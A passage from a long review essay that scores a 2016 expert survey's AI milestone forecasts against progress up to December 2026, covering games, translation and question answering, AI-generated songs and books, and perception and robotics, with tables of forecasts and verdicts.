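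This took a lot of practice. Skiing, the last game on which the human benchmark was reached, required about 78 billion frames, or 41 years of continuous play at normal speed. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Kapturowski and colleagues reached the benchmark on all 57 games with 200 times less experience. The survey set no limit on practice for this milestone, so even the first result would count.

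Scorers disagree about whether the Atari milestone has been met. Zhang and colleagues count it as met, and Grace thought in 2020 that the task was more likely than not feasible. Levermore marked it as not met in 2023. The most obvious objection to counting it as met is that the milestone covers "all" Atari games, of which there are hundreds, and Agent57 played only 57.

The way researchers chose the games weakens this objection. Bellemare and colleagues, who created the test set in 2013, drew 50 of the games at random from 123 that met a few practical conditions, such as having a single-player mode. If six of the 123 had been too hard for Agent57, a random draw of 50 would have had only about a 4% chance of missing all six. This calculation is a little generous, because by 2020 researchers had spent years improving their methods on these particular games. Still, the survey asked what a top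 laboratory could do within a year, which would probably have been enough time to deal with a few difficult games.

For most of the games, the human benchmark is also just the average score of a professional tester after about two hours of practice, far below the scores of the best human players. The milestone is still met because it specifies professional testers.

### Explaining a machine's moves

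One milestone is for AI to explain the machine's moves in "any computer game that can be played well by a machine", in a way that feels "concise and complete to a layman". Whether AI has met this milestone depends on whether the explanations also have to be true.

Language models can already give a plausible account of why a move was good in many games, which may be enough to meet the milestone. Levermore first scored it as not met, then changed his verdict to met, partly because ChatGPT had explained its own moves to him in a game of Scrabble. He also asked ChatGPT to imagine watching Agent57 play Montezuma's Revenge, and it clearly explained what the program was doing and why.

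The second test shows the problem with this reading. ChatGPT had not watched Agent57 play, so it couldn't have based its account on the program's actual choices, although an invented explanation can feel complete to someone who can't check it.

A true explanation is much harder, because a program like AlphaGo chooses its moves using millions of learned numbers and a search through possible continuations. Researchers can recover some of the reasons. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues extracted new chess ideas from DeepMind's AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then got better at finding its moves. But this took a research project, and the grandmasters were already among the best chess players in the world.

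The milestone is disputed because the word "feels" supports the easier reading and the phrase "explain the machine's choice" supports the stricter one. Under the easier reading, respondents' forecast of mid-2026 was probably a few years too late.

### Learning from little practice

The three remaining milestones limit how much a machine can practise. AlphaStar and Agent57 needed far more practice than any person does, so their success is little evidence that machines can reach these milestones.

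To meet the first of the three, a machine must beat human novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play. The nearest standard test, Atari 100k, allows a program 100,000 decisions per game, or nearly two hours of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first program to do about as well as people under that limit. EfficientZero learns to predict what will happen in the game and uses those predictions to plan ahead, so it can get much more out of each minute of real play than a program that learns only from what it has tried. Its median score across 26 games was 109% of the professional tester's. A second version raised this to about 129% in 2024.

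Neither result meets the milestone, because the programs had two hours of practice, more than five times the permitted amount. The 26 games are also an easier selection than the full set, since researchers chose ones on which existing methods could already make progress. On the other hand, the programs were competing with a professional who had practised for two hours, and novices would score less. The milestone may already be feasible, but nobody seems to have tested a program with 20 minutes of practice against real novices.

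The second task is broader. A machine gets less than ten minutes of play to learn a randomly chosen computer game, possibly a difficult one, and must then play it about as well as a novice. It may train on other games first. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023), learned new tasks in a simulated 3D world about as quickly as people did, but all of those tasks came from one family of artificial worlds. In 2025 Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 followed instructions in some commercial games that it had not trained on. That is a more varied test, but following instructions is different from playing a whole game as well as a novice.

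Newer tests come closer to the survey's wording. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares AI agents with people learning the same unfamiliar games through the same interface. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game without AI help, with extra pay for the highest scores. The comparison uses only the best one, three or five players of each game, so an agent could fall well short of them and still play as well as a typical novice.

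A fair test would also need games that aren't described in the machine's training data. Language models have been trained on guides to most popular games. The survey allowed training on other games but didn't mention guides to the game being tested. No agent has yet shown that it can handle randomly chosen games, including difficult ones, so the milestone has not been met. The aggregate forecast doesn't reach 50% until late 2028.

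The Go milestone restricts training the most, relative to how programs normally learn. The machine can train on only as many games as the best players have played (about 50,000 for Lee Sedol), a condition that some news reports left out. Respondents disagreed widely about it. Those who named years gave a 50% chance within 8.5 years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at only 10%.

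Go programs still use far more games than a human plays in a lifetime. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing itself. Within three days it surpassed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after playing 4.9 million games, about 98 times as many as Lee Sedol plays in his lifetime. After three hours, it was still playing like a beginner who tries to capture as many stones as possible. If it played at a steady rate, it had completed about 200,000 games by then, four times Lee Sedol's lifetime total.

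Wu (2019) reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo, a later program, overtook ELF OpenGo, a leading program from Facebook, after 4.2 million games, about a fifth as many as ELF OpenGo had needed. That is still 84 times Lee Sedol's total. But Wu mainly aimed to reduce the computing needed, rather than the number of games. The survey limits only the number of games, so a laboratory could use thousands of times more computing on each one, analysing variations that never appeared on the board. Go researchers have had little reason to try this, because an extra game of self-play takes very little computing.

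## How did the forecasts about language turn out?

Machines have reached five of the survey's eight language milestones. They can answer three kinds of factual question, translate everyday text and write a good history essay. No public demonstration matches the wording of the other three, which are phone banking, translating speech learned from subtitled films, and translating a newly discovered language from a single parallel text. In February 2023 Levermore counted only the three question-answering tasks as met.

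| Milestone | Even odds in the aggregate forecast | Median chance within ten years (fixed years) | Levermore, February 2023 | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer factoid questions better than an expert | 7.2 years (mid-2023) | 50% | Met | Met |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 8 years (mid-2024) | 50% | Not met | Met |
| Provide phone banking as well as human operators | 8.2 years (mid-2024) | 40% | Not met | Not met |
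| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 9.6 years (early 2026) | 25% | Not met | Met |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 9.8 years (early 2026) | 50% | Met | Met |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 10 years (mid-2026) | 40% | Met | Met |
| Translate speech in a new language, learned from subtitled films | 10 years (mid-2026) | 30% | Not met | Not met |
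| Translate a newly discovered language from one parallel text | 16.6 years (early 2033) | 20% | Not met | Not met |

### One technology for most of the tasks

In 2016 these tasks belonged to separate areas of research. Translation programs learned from millions of sentences paired with their translations, question-answering programs searched for a passage that contained the answer, and automated phone lines followed scripts. A researcher could reasonably expect progress in one area without progress in another.

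A single large language model can work on all of these tasks. It is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. The text includes translated sentences, quiz answers and history essays, so a model that predicts all of it well has to learn something about each task. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, so that it follows requests instead of just continuing the text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made models trained this way famous.

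The survey had no question about such a system, and respondents forecast each milestone separately. Under the fixed-years framing, they thought translation was twice as likely as the history essay within ten years, but the same models turned out to do both. Because the eight results share a cause, they are not independent tests of the forecasters. If language models had stopped improving in 2020, respondents would probably have been too optimistic about several milestones at once.

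General-purpose models took over even in translation, which had its own specialised programs. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest for translation systems. Most of the 36 entries in 2025 used language models, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). The best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the organisers had added for comparison. It scored 78.8 out of 100 for translation from English into Estonian, while a popular online translation service scored 60.2.

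### Translation

The translation milestone requires a machine to translate about as well as a person who is "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation". It covers most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Levermore marked it as not met after asking three bilingual friends, who all thought they could translate web pages better than AI. He admitted this was questionable evidence.

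The 2025 contest set a higher standard than the survey because it compared the systems with professional translators. The organisers also chose difficult news articles, social media threads and speech recordings, since strong systems had made easier tests uninformative. Annotators marked the errors in each translation and gave it a score out of 100.

| From English into | Best system | Professional translation |
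|---|---|---|
| Czech | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| Simplified Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |

The best systems beat the professional translations into Czech and Chinese, and came within two points of them for Arabic. The Arabic test was stricter than the survey's wording, because it required the Egyptian dialect and systems tended to write standard Arabic instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the professionals in ten of the contest's 16 language pairs.

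These scores are rough. A single annotator judged all the translations into Czech, and the annotators for Chinese agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.23). A researcher who checked the Serbian results found obviously wrong words that the annotators had missed and correct passages they had marked as errors. A difference of a point or two therefore means little. But an untrained bilingual would presumably score well below a professional, so the systems could be somewhat worse than they appear and still meet the milestone.

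Machine translation systems probably matched untrained bilinguals by 2024. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked up where professional translations had ranked in earlier contests. In 2022 and 2023 a professional translation came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 none came first in any of the three pairs. The two German ones came 6th and 9th out of 19, and the Spanish one came 8th out of 15. The aggregate forecast gave even odds by mid-2024, so it was either on time or slightly late, depending on how much earlier the systems had overtaken untrained bilinguals.

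Professional translations are not always a high standard, though. Before 2024, only one failed to come first. It was a translation from Chinese into English that ranked 12th out of 16, and annotators found errors in 87% of its segments. Systems may sometimes have beaten a professional who was working quickly for modest pay.

Fiction received the highest scores of any type of text in the 2025 contest, but the organisers warn that counting errors can miss an author's voice or a reader's enjoyment. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) supports that warning. Still, professional literary translators are far more skilled than the bilinguals in the survey question, and the question was about "most types of text", not literature in particular.

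Leading models also make mistakes that a fluent bilingual probably wouldn't. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples, in 109 languages, that such models mistranslate. One is an English sentence about two new nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the Czech word for a female nurse. But the project accepted an example only if at least eight of ten machine translations failed, so the collection can't show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary text. The paper also notes that people sometimes claim "layman human parity" for the major languages, a phrase very close to the survey's wording.

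The milestone doesn't cover languages with little written text, where machine translation remains weaker. In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), evaluators rated medical texts in Tetun, a language of East Timor. Human translations averaged 4.43 out of 5, and those by language models averaged 4.02.

New comparisons between machine and human translation are becoming harder to find. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) encouraged its translators to correct machine output instead of translating from scratch, but translations made that way no longer provide an independent standard for judging machines. It also planned to do without human translations for many language pairs.

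### Factual questions

Two of the question-answering milestones require a machine to look up "easily Googleable" questions on the internet and answer them better than an expert on the topic who can also go online. One covers factoids, such as the name of the poison in oleander plants, and the other covers open-ended questions, such as what it means if the lights dim when someone turns on a microwave.

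The earliest good evidence concerns open-ended questions. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave a version of the language model GPT-3 a text-based web browser and trained it to write answers with references. Evaluators preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time. The people were not experts on each topic, so this result fell short of the milestone. But it came more than four years before the date by which the aggregate forecast gave the milestone a 50% chance, and later models are far better at searching and writing.

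For factoid questions, the best comparison uses SimpleQA, a set of short questions that OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). OpenAI chose questions that its own models tended to get wrong. People with internet access matched the reference answers on 94% of a sample of the questions. In September 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported 97% for a model that could search the web. OpenAI had estimated that about 3% of the reference answers were wrong or unclear, so little room for improvement remained.

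This comparison has two weaknesses. The questions and answers had been public for almost a year, so a search could have turned up the answer key. The people were trained annotators, not experts on each subject. But an expert has only a small advantage over a careful searcher on questions like these, and SimpleQA is harder than a random selection of things people look up. The milestone doesn't require a machine to be right every time, and experts aren't always right either.

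The third milestone is to give good answers to factual questions that have no definite correct answer, such as whether the thylacine, an Australian marsupial last seen alive in the 1930s, is extinct. The answers don't have to be better than an expert's or anyone else's. A good answer sets out the evidence and indicates how strong it is. Language models could do this by early 2023.

Respondents expected AI to master factoid questions first and questions without settled answers last. That order made sense in 2016, when computers were good at looking up facts but couldn't discuss them well. The first version of ChatGPT had nearly the opposite strengths. It could write a sensible page about why birth rates fall as countries grow richer, but it had no access to the web and often invented dates, names and references. Language models became reliable on obscure facts only after developers connected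 them to search engines.

### The history essay

The essay has to earn high grades in a high-school history class and pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016, plagiarism detectors looked for passages copied from existing texts. Language models usually pass them because they write new sentences. Programs that try to recognise AI writing became common only after ChatGPT, so respondents wouldn't have understood the milestone to require passing one.

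When Levermore marked the essay milestone as not met in February 2023, the public evidence supported him. A high-school teacher had graded two history essays by ChatGPT and given neither more than 9 out of 20. Within weeks, Levermore agreed that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was good enough to meet the milestone.

The Bing chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model received a 5, the highest grade, on the Advanced Placement exam in United States history, which American high-school students take for college credit. Essays account for 40% of the marks, so a student could in theory get a 5 with mediocre essays, but probably not with bad ones.

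GPT-4 finished its main training in August 2022, so it could probably have written the essay six months before Levermore's verdict, though nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could have known.

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which researchers submitted GPT-4's answers to psychology exams at the University of Reading under the names of invented students. The markers, who didn't know that a machine had written the answers, raised no concerns about 94% of the submissions, and on average gave them higher grades than real students got. The survey asked about high-school history essays, but university psychology exams should be harder.

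The aggregate forecast for the essay was early 2026, about three years too late. Respondents who named years did much better than those who gave probabilities. Their median date for a 50% chance was mid-2023, seven years after the survey and a few months after GPT-4's release. Those who gave probabilities put the median chance within ten years at 25%.

### Phone banking

The phone banking milestone requires a machine to serve customers as well as human operators do, without annoying them more than the operators would. It includes many one-off tasks, such as ordering a replacement card or explaining part of the bank's website. Besides holding a conversation, the machine has to confirm who is calling, use the bank's records correctly and recognise attempted fraud.

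The best-known early results came from Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 it reported that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. These were typed chats, however, and human agents handled the other third, which probably included many of the harder cases. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive said the company had focused too much on cutting costs and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began hiring people again.

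In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of phone calls to staff. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts.

Neither company's retreat proves that the milestone was infeasible. Each used the system it had bought or built, not the best that a leading laboratory could have made in a year, and the models have improved a lot since. Banks also have reasons for caution unrelated to the systems' ability. If a machine wrongly transfers a customer's savings, the bank may have to repay the customer and explain the error to a regulator.

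Banks spend large sums on call centres, so they have a strong reason to publicise a machine that is as good as their staff. But no bank seems to have published the obvious test, which would assign the full range of calls at random to machines and people, then compare how many problems each solved and how annoyed the callers were. A machine that solved every problem might still annoy callers more, because some customers dislike talking to machines. The milestone remains unmet for lack of such a test, although a leading laboratory working with a bank could probably pass it by now.

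### New languages

Language models owe much of their skill to the amount of text they have seen, but a new language would have little text to learn from. Having little text also causes errors in existing languages. In the 2025 translation contest, systems often produced Swahili when asked for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with using automatic scores to choose the best of several machine translations. The scoring programs picked a text in the wrong language for about 150 of 3,277 documents. Most of these texts were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian.

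However, these systems had no textbook to study, while both new-language milestones give the machine something to learn from. In the harder one, the machine has to translate a text from an unknown and difficult language into English as well as a team of human experts. It has one other document, written in both languages, that contains every word of the text.

The closest experiments involve Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave language models a Kalamang grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. One of the researchers learned from the same materials and translated better than any of the models. About five months later, in February 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could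 read the whole book at once, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all of the benefit of the grammar book came from its translated example sentences, and very little from its explanations of grammar. The survey allowed the machine only a document in two languages, but such a document also consists of translated sentences, so the experiment is closer to the milestone than it first appears.

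Google reported that Gemini matched a person at translating into Kalamang, but this still falls short of the milestone, which requires translation into English. Gemini was also compared with only one learner, while a team of experienced linguists could spend months working through a text and checking each other's guesses. The milestone has not been met, but the aggregate forecast doesn't reach 50% until early 2033, so respondents may still prove too cautious.

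The other new-language milestone requires a machine to translate speech after learning the language from "unlimited films with subtitles in the new language". It can also train on translations and subtitled films in other languages. It is unclear which language people speak in the films. If they speak the new language, the machine can learn to transcribe it, but it gets no translations and has to work out what words mean from the pictures and from how people use the words. If they speak a familiar language, the subtitles provide unlimited translations, but the machine never hears the new language.

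Researchers have made progress on the separate steps. By 2018 several groups had trained programs to translate between English and French without giving them any translated sentences, by matching the patterns of word use in the two languages. This method works much less well for very different languages. In November 2025 Meta released a system that transcribes speech in more than 1,600 languages and can be extended to others with a handful of recorded examples.

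No public experiment seems to have combined these steps under the survey's conditions, so this milestone also counts as unmet. The forecast of a 50% chance by mid-2026 may still have been reasonable. The question doesn't specify how good the translation has to be. Laboratories have also had little reason to attempt the task, since any real language with thousands of subtitled films also has plenty of translated text.

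## How did the forecasts about songs and bestsellers turn out?

AI can now produce songs that people buy, stream and mistake for human work, but it has not clearly met any of the survey's three creative milestones. The Top 40 milestone is disputed, because the most successful AI-generated song in the United States seems to have peaked at No. 58 on the main singles chart. No public test matches the wording of the milestone for imitating a particular artist, and no *New York Times* bestseller appears to have been written mainly by AI. Levermore marked all three milestones as not met in February 2023. The aggregate forecast doesn't reach 50% for any of them until 2027 or later.

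| Milestone | Even odds in the aggregate forecast | Median chance within ten years (fixed years) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40, as finished audio | 11.4 years (late 2027) | 27.5% | Disputed |
| Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist | 10.8 years (early 2027) | 60% | Not met |
| Write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 33 years (mid-2049) | 1% | Not met |

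### What a chart position measures

The Top 40 and bestseller milestones require work that is "good enough" to reach a list, but the lists measure popularity, which depends on fame, marketing and luck as well as quality.

In 2013, J. K. Rowling published a detective novel, *The Cuckoo's Calling*, under the name Robert Galbraith. It sold about 1,500 hardback copies in Britain in three months. Within weeks of a newspaper revealing that she had written it, the book was at the top of the *New York Times* list, with no change to the text.

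The role of luck is harder to see because each song or book is normally released only once. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts of Columbia University got around this with a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw no information about other people's choices. The rest were split into eight groups and could see how often earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the results for the others varied widely. One song ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently, first in one group and 40th in another.

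A machine's song could therefore be good enough for the Top 40 without reaching it, or reach it mainly because a well-known person released it.

### A song for the Top 40

The survey required the system to output the complete song as an audio file, so a tune and lyrics for people to perform would not be enough. Generating audio is difficult because a second of CD-quality sound consists of 44,100 numbers per channel. Jukebox, which OpenAI released in 2020, compressed recordings into much shorter sequences of codes. It learned to predict the next code, much as a language model predicts the next word, and then turned its predictions back into sound. Jukebox could sing lyrics that people gave it, but its songs were noisy, and a minute of music took about nine hours to generate. By 2024, commercial generators such as Suno and Udio could turn a written description into a full song with vocals in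 about a minute.

Songs from these generators began to appear on *Billboard* magazine's charts in 2025.

| Song and act | Chart position | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| "Walk My Walk", Breaking Rust | No. 1, Country Digital Song Sales (2025) | Prompts |
| "How Was I Supposed to Know?", Xania Monet | No. 20, Hot R&B Songs, and No. 30, Adult R&B Airplay (2025) | Lyrics |
| "Find Your Rest", Solomon Ray | No. 3, Hot Gospel Songs (2025) | Some of the lyrics, and the mixing |
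| "Rubberz", Fenix Flexin | No. 58, Hot 100 (2026) | Disputed, but probably included extra vocals |

The first of these results is the least impressive, although "Walk My Walk" needed the least human work. Few people still pay for downloads, so a small number of buyers can put a song on a sales chart. ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) reports that the country chart requires only about a thousand sales. VICE's *At least one AI generated artist has appeared on the Billboard charts* reports that 1,000 downloads put an AI act in 14th place on a Christian music chart. According to TechRound, AI-assisted acts held about a third of the top ten places on the country sales chart dated 15 November 2025.

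Xania Monet's success is better evidence of broad appeal. Telisha Jones, a Mississippi woman, created the act. She writes the lyrics and uses Suno for the music. The songs had 44.4 million official streams in the United States, and one got enough radio play to reach an R&B airplay chart. But that chart is much narrower than the Hot 100, which combines streams, radio play and sales across all genres. The top 40 of the Hot 100 is the most natural reading of "US Top 40".

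The song "Rubberz" came closest to what the forecasts described. Fenix Flexin, a Los Angeles rapper who appears to sing on it with a British accent, denied for months that AI had made it. The producer Medasin then showed that a generator called Treblo could easily reproduce the vocal style. The filename of an early clip of the song also included "Sonauto", Treblo's previous name. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) reports that the magazine ran the song through Treblo's own detection tool and got the result "Very likely Treblo". The company says the tool wrongly flags fewer than one song in 10,000.

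It is less clear how much of the recording is human. Catlin (2026), in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With*, reports that Fenix Flexin eventually admitted using AI but said it had nothing to do with the recording process. Medasin says Fenix Flexin took Treblo's finished song and layered his own voice underneath to make it look real. If so, the generator produced nearly everything listeners noticed, though the released version wasn't simply the generator's output.

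Fenix Flexin also had advantages an unknown act would lack. He was a founding member of an established rap group, and the argument over whether AI generated the song gave it publicity. Defector's *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts* attributes some of its appeal to the odd combination of rap lyrics and 1980s pop, which quickly gets people's attention on TikTok. Stereogum's reviewer thought the song was terrible, but the milestone depends on popular taste.

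The Korea Daily's *AI music — '0 Copyright Fee' AI Track Claims #1 on Melon Chart* (2026) reports that an AI-generated ballad spent three consecutive days in November at No. 1 on Melon, a large South Korean streaming service. Korean listeners may want different things from American ones, and one service's daily chart is easier to top than a national weekly chart, but the ballad reached first place, while the survey asked only about reaching the US Top 40.

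"Rubberz" reached No. 58, so AI has not met the milestone if it requires an actual place in the Top 40. If it requires only a song of that quality, AI has probably met it. The milestone covers what one of the best-funded laboratories could do within a year, and a start-up's app has already produced most of "Rubberz". Promotion or luck could easily explain the 18 places between that song and the Top 40. The second reading fits the words "good enough" better, but nobody can confirm that a song is that good without a hit, so the verdict is disputed.

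### Rules that keep AI songs off the charts

The literal reading may soon be impossible to satisfy. In July 2026 the three largest record companies proposed that charts should accept a song made with AI only if the AI tool is licensed, a human was the main creator and nobody has manipulated the streaming figures. Associated Press' *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026) reports that Australia's record industry association barred wholly AI-generated tracks from its official charts in August. Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026) adds that the association drew on principles from the global industry body.

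*Billboard* has been more permissive. Saving Country Music's *From Bad to Catastrophic*, a hostile account of AI acts on the country chart, complains that the magazine labels these acts "virtual" but still counts their downloads. If *Billboard* adopted the record companies' conditions, a song made entirely by a machine, which is what the milestone describes, could not enter the Top 40 however many people played it.

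Songs that AI writes and people perform might still qualify for the charts. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) points out that the new rules apply to the recording, not to AI's part in the writing. Such a hit would show that machines can write popular songs, but it wouldn't meet the milestone, which requires the system to produce the audio too.

### A new song by a particular artist

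Respondents who gave probabilities thought AI was more than twice as likely to imitate a particular artist convincingly within ten years as to produce a Top 40 hit. Among those who named years, the median date was the same for both tasks. Imitation avoids the problem of fame, because listeners can judge a recording without knowing who made it.

Most listening tests, however, address an easier question, whether a song is by a human or a machine. In 2025 the polling company Ipsos played three tracks, two of them AI-generated, to 9,000 people in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer. Deezer announced that 97% couldn't tell the difference. That figure seems to count anyone who misjudged even one track, and a person tossing a coin for each track would do so 87.5% of the time. The listeners did only somewhat worse than chance, but that still suggests that many of them took the AI tracks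 for human ones.

A Brazilian team led by the computer scientist Flavio Figueiredo ran a more informative test in the same year. Listeners heard one Suno song and one human song, and had to identify the Suno song. They did little better than chance when the researchers paired the songs at random, but were right about two thirds of the time when the songs were similar, because they could concentrate on details such as the vocals. This suggests that imitations of a particular artist may be easier to detect, since an experienced Taylor Swift listener can compare a supposed new song with more than two hundred real ones.

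The best-known imitation is "Heart on My Sleeve", which appeared in April 2023 with AI vocals resembling Drake and the Weeknd. It attracted millions of views before Universal Music Group had it removed. An anonymous human wrote and produced the song, and AI supplied only the voices, but the milestone also requires the machine to compose something the artist might have written.

A proper test would be hard to arrange. Devoted fans know every song their favourite artist has released, so researchers would need the artist's help to get unreleased songs for comparison. Record companies have little reason to cooperate. In 2024 they sued the music generators Suno and Udio for training on their recordings without permission, though some of those cases have since been settled. Commercial generators also generally refuse requests that name an artist. A leading laboratory with access to a singer's recordings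 might well succeed, but nobody has publicly shown that a system can fool experienced listeners, so the milestone has not been met.

Grace saw more at stake in this milestone than in most. In AI Impacts' summary of the results, she asked whether superstar musicians would survive if machines could make cheaper songs that sounded like Taylor Swift's and were just as good. The legal obstacles to testing such a system would also make it hard to sell its songs.

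### A bestselling novel or short story

Respondents considered writing a bestseller much harder for AI than writing a hit song. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance of a bestseller was 1% within ten years, 25% within twenty and 62.5% within fifty.

When Zhang and colleagues asked a new group of researchers about the same milestone in 2019, the forecast date for a 50% chance was 2034, which was 24.7 years earlier than the 2016 survey's forecast. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may explain the change. The 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve the milestone and make it public, while the 2016 survey asked when it would become feasible. This difference should have pushed the date later, so the real change in opinion was probably larger.

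However, that comparison uses the reanalysed 2016 date of 2059, not the aggregate forecast of 2049. The 2019 survey averaged only about 37 forecasts per milestone, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The 2019 group also expected a Top 40 song sooner.

The best evidence about quality comes from short passages. In 2025 the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty and two colleagues asked writers with graduate training in creative writing to imitate 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same, and 159 readers compared the results without knowing which were AI-written. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, expert readers preferred the AI's excerpts, by a wide margin for style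 and a smaller one for quality.

This result is striking because the human writers were trained professionals and the judges included experts. But a 450-word excerpt is less than 1% of a typical novel. It doesn't need a plot that holds together or characters who change, and it can't show whether readers would finish the book and recommend it to friends. On the other hand, the writers were imitating prizewinning literature, and many bestsellers are thrillers and romances with plainer prose.

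The survey also allowed a short story, which is much easier than a novel for a machine to keep consistent. But the *New York Times* list ranks books, so a story would normally have to sell as a book on its own, and very few do. This makes it hard to say what "good enough" means for a short story.

Authors have used AI in successful books. Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's main literary awards, in January 2024 and said that about 5% of her novel came word for word from ChatGPT, which is far less than a machine writing the whole book. A bestselling author who had relied on AI much more heavily might not admit it, as Fenix Flexin didn't at first, so the lack of a known case is weaker evidence that none exists.

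The bestseller milestone has not been met, because no public evidence shows that a machine can write a whole book with a bestseller's appeal. Even so, the forecast of a 50% chance by 2049 now looks much too late. Less than ten years after the survey, a model with extra training could already outdo professional writers over a single page, and the remaining difficulty is sustaining that quality over a 300-page book.

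## How did the forecasts about sight, speech, robots and driving turn out?

Machines have met four of the survey's eight milestones in perception and robotics. They can sort pictures of unfamiliar objects, show a filmed scene from a new angle, transcribe speech in a noisy room and outrun the fastest people over 5 kilometres. Whether they can recognise an object after seeing it once is disputed. No public demonstration matches the survey's wording for reading aloud, folding laundry or assembling LEGO. Respondents had thought folding laundry and assembling LEGO were nearly twice as likely as the 5-kilometre race to be feasible within ten years.

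| Milestone | Even odds in the aggregate forecast | Median chance within ten years (fixed years) | Levermore, February 2023 | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort images of unseen kinds of object into classes | 4.5 years (late 2020; simple median) | 50% | Met | Met |
| Recognise an object from one labelled image | 9.4 years (late 2025) | 25% | Not met | Disputed |
| Show a filmed scene from a very different angle | 11.6 years (around the end of 2027) | 50% | Met | Met |
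| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 7.8 years (early 2024) | 65% | Met | Met |
| Read aloud so that an expert can't tell it from a voice actor | 9 years (mid-2025) | 50% | Not met | Not met |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 5.6 years (around the start of 2022) | 55% | Not met | Not met |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 years (late 2024) | 57.5% | Not met | Not met |
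| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets | 11.8 years (early 2028) | 30% | Not met | Met |

### Unfamiliar objects

Suppose a program has trained on labelled pictures of dogs, cars and chairs, and then gets a pile of unlabelled pictures of kettles, beavers and violins. To meet the sorting milestone, it has to group the pictures by the kind of thing they show, but it doesn't have to name the groups.

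A standard test for this uses ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs mentioned in the survey question. The program trains on 882 labelled classes, then sorts pictures from 30 others into groups. The best programs of 2018 put about 74% of the pictures in the right group. In 2021 Enrico Fini and colleagues reached about 91%. Their program made two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and learned to put both in the same group. It also had to keep the groups about equal in size, so it couldn't put every picture in one group.

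The researchers told the program how many groups to make, which helped. But the milestone has no condition about the number of groups and no human standard, and roughly 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, so 91% is a good result. The result came within about a year of the simple median. Respondents who named years thought the task 90% likely within 6.5 years, or by late 2022, while those who gave probabilities thought it only 50% likely within ten.

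The one-image milestone is harder to judge. After seeing one labelled picture of a platypus, the program has to recognise platypuses in nature photographs as well as a typical person would. The usual method trains a network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures of similar things get similar lists. A new photograph then gets the label of the example whose list is closest to its own.

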